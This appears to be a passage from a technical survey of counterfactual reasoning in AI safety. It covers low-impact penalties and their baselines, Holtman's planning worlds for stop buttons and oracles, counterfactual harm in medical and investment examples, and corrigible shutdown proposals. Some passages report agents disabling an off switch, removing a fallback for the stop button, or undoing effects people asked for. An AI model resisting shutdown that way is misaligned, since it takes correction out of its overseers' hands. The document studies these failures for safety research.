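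If the penalty's baseline is a world where the agent never acted, the agent has a reason to undo its lasting effects, even the ones people asked for. A baseline where the agent skips only its latest action removes that reason, but it also gives the agent no reason to undo damage. A designer could keep the first baseline and exempt the intended effect from the penalty. This requires describing what the task is for, which takes far fewer words than listing everything the agent might break.

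"Doing nothing" is ambiguous. Armstrong and Levinstein, in a 2017 paper on low-impact AI, took it to mean that nobody ever switches the agent on, while Krakovna and colleagues used an action that has no effect. If a household robot were switched on but stood still all day, its owner might call a repairer, which the owner wouldn't do if the robot had never been switched on. Compared with standing still, the robot's ordinary work would then count as an impact because it prevented the repairer's visit.

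Conditioning on inaction would be worse. An agent that rescues every vase it sees does nothing only when there is no vase to rescue, so its inaction would be evidence that nothing was at risk.

Inaction can also be disastrous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which would crash at almost any moment if the agent driving it did nothing. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car would not be penalized. They also tested whether agents would disable an off switch that would stop them before they reached their goal. When the baseline was inaction from the start, agents disabled the switch if the penalty counted only lost abilities, but left it alone if the penalty counted gained abilities too. This is probably because an agent that does nothing gets switched off and can then do very little, so disabling the switch only adds to its abilities.

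Researchers are still changing both the penalty and the baseline. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation, which penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. The paper's method adjusts the weight of the penalty while the agent runs, which guarantees a limit on the rate of violations. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a reference point that Kosoy proposed in 2021, the expected performance of an agent that hands every decision to a human. This would help with the car, because a human would steer, but the standard would be only as good as the human's decisions.

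### Planning in a second model

In Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), the designer specifies the comparison world. The agent learns a model of the real world, and the designer writes a second model, called the planning world, which may reuse what the agent has learned but deliberately differs from reality. The agent works out which action would be best in the planning world and performs that action in the real one. Holtman uses the method for an emergency stop button, a terminal through which people can correct the agent's reward function, and an oracle.

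Holtman uses the same mathematics as Pearl but for another purpose. Pearl's models are theories about the world, which an observation can refute, while Holtman's are specifications. For example, a model of a dice game might rule out a score of 12 from two ones. If a player rolls two ones and writes down 12, the model is wrong if it is a theory, but the player is wrong if it is a specification. Because Holtman's planning worlds are specified, no fact about which possible world is closest can refute them.

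The designer no longer has to discover what would truly have happened, but still has to choose a supposition that makes the agent behave well. If the planning world is a copy of the learned model in which the button always stays up, then, as under the do-operator, the agent has no use for the arm but removes the fallback. If the designer instead writes a planning world in which nobody ever wants to stop the agent, the agent leaves the fallback alone.

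The choice between changing the button and changing people's wishes existed before, but it now appears in a diagram that other people can inspect, which is an advantage. Part of the difficulty remains hidden because the first planning world relies on what the agent has learned about how people behave. If the button has never failed, the agent has never seen how people respond when it fails.

A dice example of Holtman's shows that a pair of models can leave out how chance events in one world relate to those in the other. In the real game, a player throws a green die and a red die and adds the numbers. In the second model, the red die has a six on every side. Holtman gives the probability that the second score is higher than the first as 5/6, which is correct if the green die shows the same number in both worlds. If each world had its own throw of the green die, the probability would be 20/27,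 or about 0.74. The difference doesn't affect an agent that only compares averages within the planning world, but it matters for any rule that compares the two worlds case by case.

Planning in a false model also leads to bad bets. An agent that plans as if nobody wants to stop it will accept a bet that it wins if people never press the button, no matter how much it loses if they do. The agent described by Soares and colleagues in 2015 does the same.

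Unlike the random erasures, the erasure in Holtman's oracle happens only in the planning world, so people can read every answer. The drawback is that there are no real cases against which to check the oracle's predictions about unread answers.

### Patients who would have recovered anyway

Many ethical codes treat causing a death as worse than failing to prevent one. To give an AI system the same priority, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from a common philosophical definition, on which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. They replace "without it" with a default action $\bar{a}$, such as giving a placebo. The harm of an action $a$ that led to an outcome $y$ is then

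$$h(a, y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar{a}} = y^* \mid a, y)\, \max\{0,\; U(\bar{a}, y^*) - U(a, y)\}$$

We calculate the probability using Pearl's three steps. We observe how a patient fared, work out how the same patient would have fared under the default, and count only the cases where the patient would have done better.

In their main example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 patients in 100 and does nothing for the other 40, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 recover in total. Treatment 2 cures 80 and kills 20 through an allergic reaction. Both have the same recovery rate, but treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone who dies on it would have died without it. If the allergy is unrelated to the disease, half of the 20 patients killed by treatment 2 would have recovered untreated, so it harms 10 patients in 100.

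As with the two boxes in Armstrong's puzzle, no trial can tell these treatments apart. If 50 in 100 recover without treatment and 80 in 100 recover with it, any of these groups of patients would fit:

| Patients in every 100 | No harm | Some harm | Most harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover either way | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Recover only if treated | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Die only if treated | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Die either way | 20 | 10 | 0 |

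The rate of harm can be anything from 0 to 20 in 100, which affects what an agent should do. Richens and colleagues subtract the harm, multiplied by $\lambda$, from the ordinary utility. If survival is worth 1 and $\lambda$ is 2, no treatment is worth 0.5, while treatment is worth 0.8, 0.6 or 0.4 in the three columns, so the agent withholds treatment in the last column. Where the mechanism is unknown, they suggest using the highest rate of harm that fits the data. This guarantees that avoiding harm gets the intended priority, but here the agent would withhold even treatment 1, which harms nobody and saves 30 lives in 100.

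They also prove that, under mild conditions, any objective based only on actions, circumstances and outcomes leads to needless harm of this kind in some environment. The proof constructs environments with identical outcome statistics but different rates of harm. This limits their own method too, because an agent can't calculate the harm from those statistics alone. It also needs to know something about how the treatments work.

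In a model of patients' responses to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, one dose had 90% less expected harm and only 2% less benefit than the dose with the greatest average benefit. The model assumes that the same random factors shape a patient's response at every dose. A trial that gives each patient one dose can't test this assumption.

Aversion to harm also differs from aversion to risk. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages an investment with an uncertain return. It can multiply the stake by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment. An assistant that dislikes variance never makes the clever trade, however strong its dislike, because it treats ordinary market losses as if it had caused them. An assistant with enough aversion to harm makes the trade because the client is then better off whatever the market does.

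### Harm compared with what?

The definition leaves the default action open, and the result depends heavily on it. Using the example's numbers and treating the patients' relevant traits as independent, we can work out how many in 100 each choice harms:

| Comparison | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With no treatment | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| With treatment 1 | 30 | 0 | 16 |
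| With the best option for each patient | 46 | 16 | 16 |

Richens and colleagues think the context determines which action someone's behaviour should be compared with. A passing stranger who does nothing harms nobody, because the comparison is also with doing nothing. But if a doctor does nothing when guidelines require treatment 1, the comparison is with giving that treatment, and the doctor harms 30 patients in 100.

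The last row is close to a rival definition in Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), which uses a default level of utility instead of a default action. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level when another action would have led to a better one. On this comparison, the two treatments are equally harmful, because treatment 1 lets some patients die who would have survived on treatment 2. That standard may be fair if the doctor can tell in advance which patients are allergic, but it is strange otherwise.

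The problem of the bombs arises again when other people react to what an agent does. Alice steals $1 from Bob, who had $2. If she hadn't, Eve would have stolen both dollars. Bob would have been worse off without Alice's theft, so on the plain definition she did him no harm. Richens and colleagues avoid this verdict by keeping Eve's actual behaviour fixed. In the imagined world where Alice doesn't steal, Eve then steals nothing either, so Bob keeps $2 and the harm is 1.

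But they also consider a case with the same equations. Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't stop her, shoots Bob so that he dies painlessly. This time they let Eve's behaviour change and conclude that Alice did Bob no harm overall. Both verdicts are reasonable, but the equations are identical, so a machine couldn't get both from the causal model alone, and someone has to specify which reactions to hold fixed.

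### The dispute over counterfactual utilities

Harm is one example of a counterfactual utility, which depends on what would have happened under the other options as well as on what did happen. Statisticians have recently argued about whether such utilities are even coherent. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, respond to an objection from Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil based on Russian roulette. A player must choose between a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. Suppose the utility is 1 if the player survives with the first gun and would have died with the second, 0.5 if the player survives with the second and would have died with the first, and 0 otherwise. If the two results are independent, the second gun's advantage is

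$$0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{6} \times \tfrac{6}{7} - \tfrac{5}{6} \times \tfrac{1}{7} = -\tfrac{1}{21}$$

So the rule recommends the more dangerous gun. Koch and colleagues reply that the utility is foolish for this choice but might suit another. They apply the same numbers to a judge deciding whether to impose cash bail. Bail prevents the rearrest of 14% of defendants but causes the rearrest of another 12%. A judge who gives more weight to the harm the state causes could reasonably release people.

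Another objection, from Amit Sawant and Mats Stensrud, is that these preferences can be circular. Suppose three treatments each lead to one of three equally likely health scores: 2, 4 or 9 for A, 1, 6 or 8 for B, and 3, 5 or 7 for C. If the results are independent, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. An agent that values having chosen the better of two options therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

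Koch and colleagues prove that the preferences nevertheless satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility if we define them over complete descriptions, which include the outcomes of the options not taken. Choosing A when the alternative was B then differs from choosing A when the alternative was C, so the preferences no longer form a circle. The proof shows that the preferences are logically coherent, but it is less reassuring to a designer, because an agent that is offered the treatments two at a time still chooses in a circle. Evaluating all three together gives a consistent ranking, but the preference between two options can then depend on a third that isn't available.

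They also identify which counterfactual utilities we can calculate from trial data without knowing the mechanism. These are the additive ones, which add up a separate term for each option's outcome. With only two options, an additive utility always ranks them as some ordinary utility would. It can't count a death more heavily because the patient would otherwise have lived, since that depends on two outcomes jointly. Trial data therefore can't support the aversion to harm in the treatment example without further assumptions.

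Gelman and Mikhaeil's own remedy is to compare each option's average outcome before applying the utility. Koch and colleagues show that the result depends on how one writes the formula. Two versions that agree when every outcome is either life or death lead to opposite choices about the guns when we put in the averages.

### Shutdown without a comparison

Two proposals try to make agents accept shutdown without working out what they would have got otherwise. Thornley's agents have incomplete preferences. They have no preference between a longer run and a shorter one, even if either is slightly improved. They need no compensation for an early shutdown, but they also can't weigh a longer useful life against a shorter one, so they may neglect easy precautions against accidents that would end their work. If they assess each length of run by ordinary conditional probability, the arm in the coin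 case may tempt them as well, because a long run would then mean heads. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* instead gives the agent five separate utility functions in strict order: deference to people, keeping the off switch usable, truthfulness, low impact and finally the task. The agent obeys a shutdown command because deference outranks the task, whatever the task is worth. This gives up indifference and any trade-off between the levels, so a slight gain in deference outweighs any amount of useful work. It still relies partly on counterfactuals, since the low-impact function extends attainable utility preservation and so needs its own baseline.
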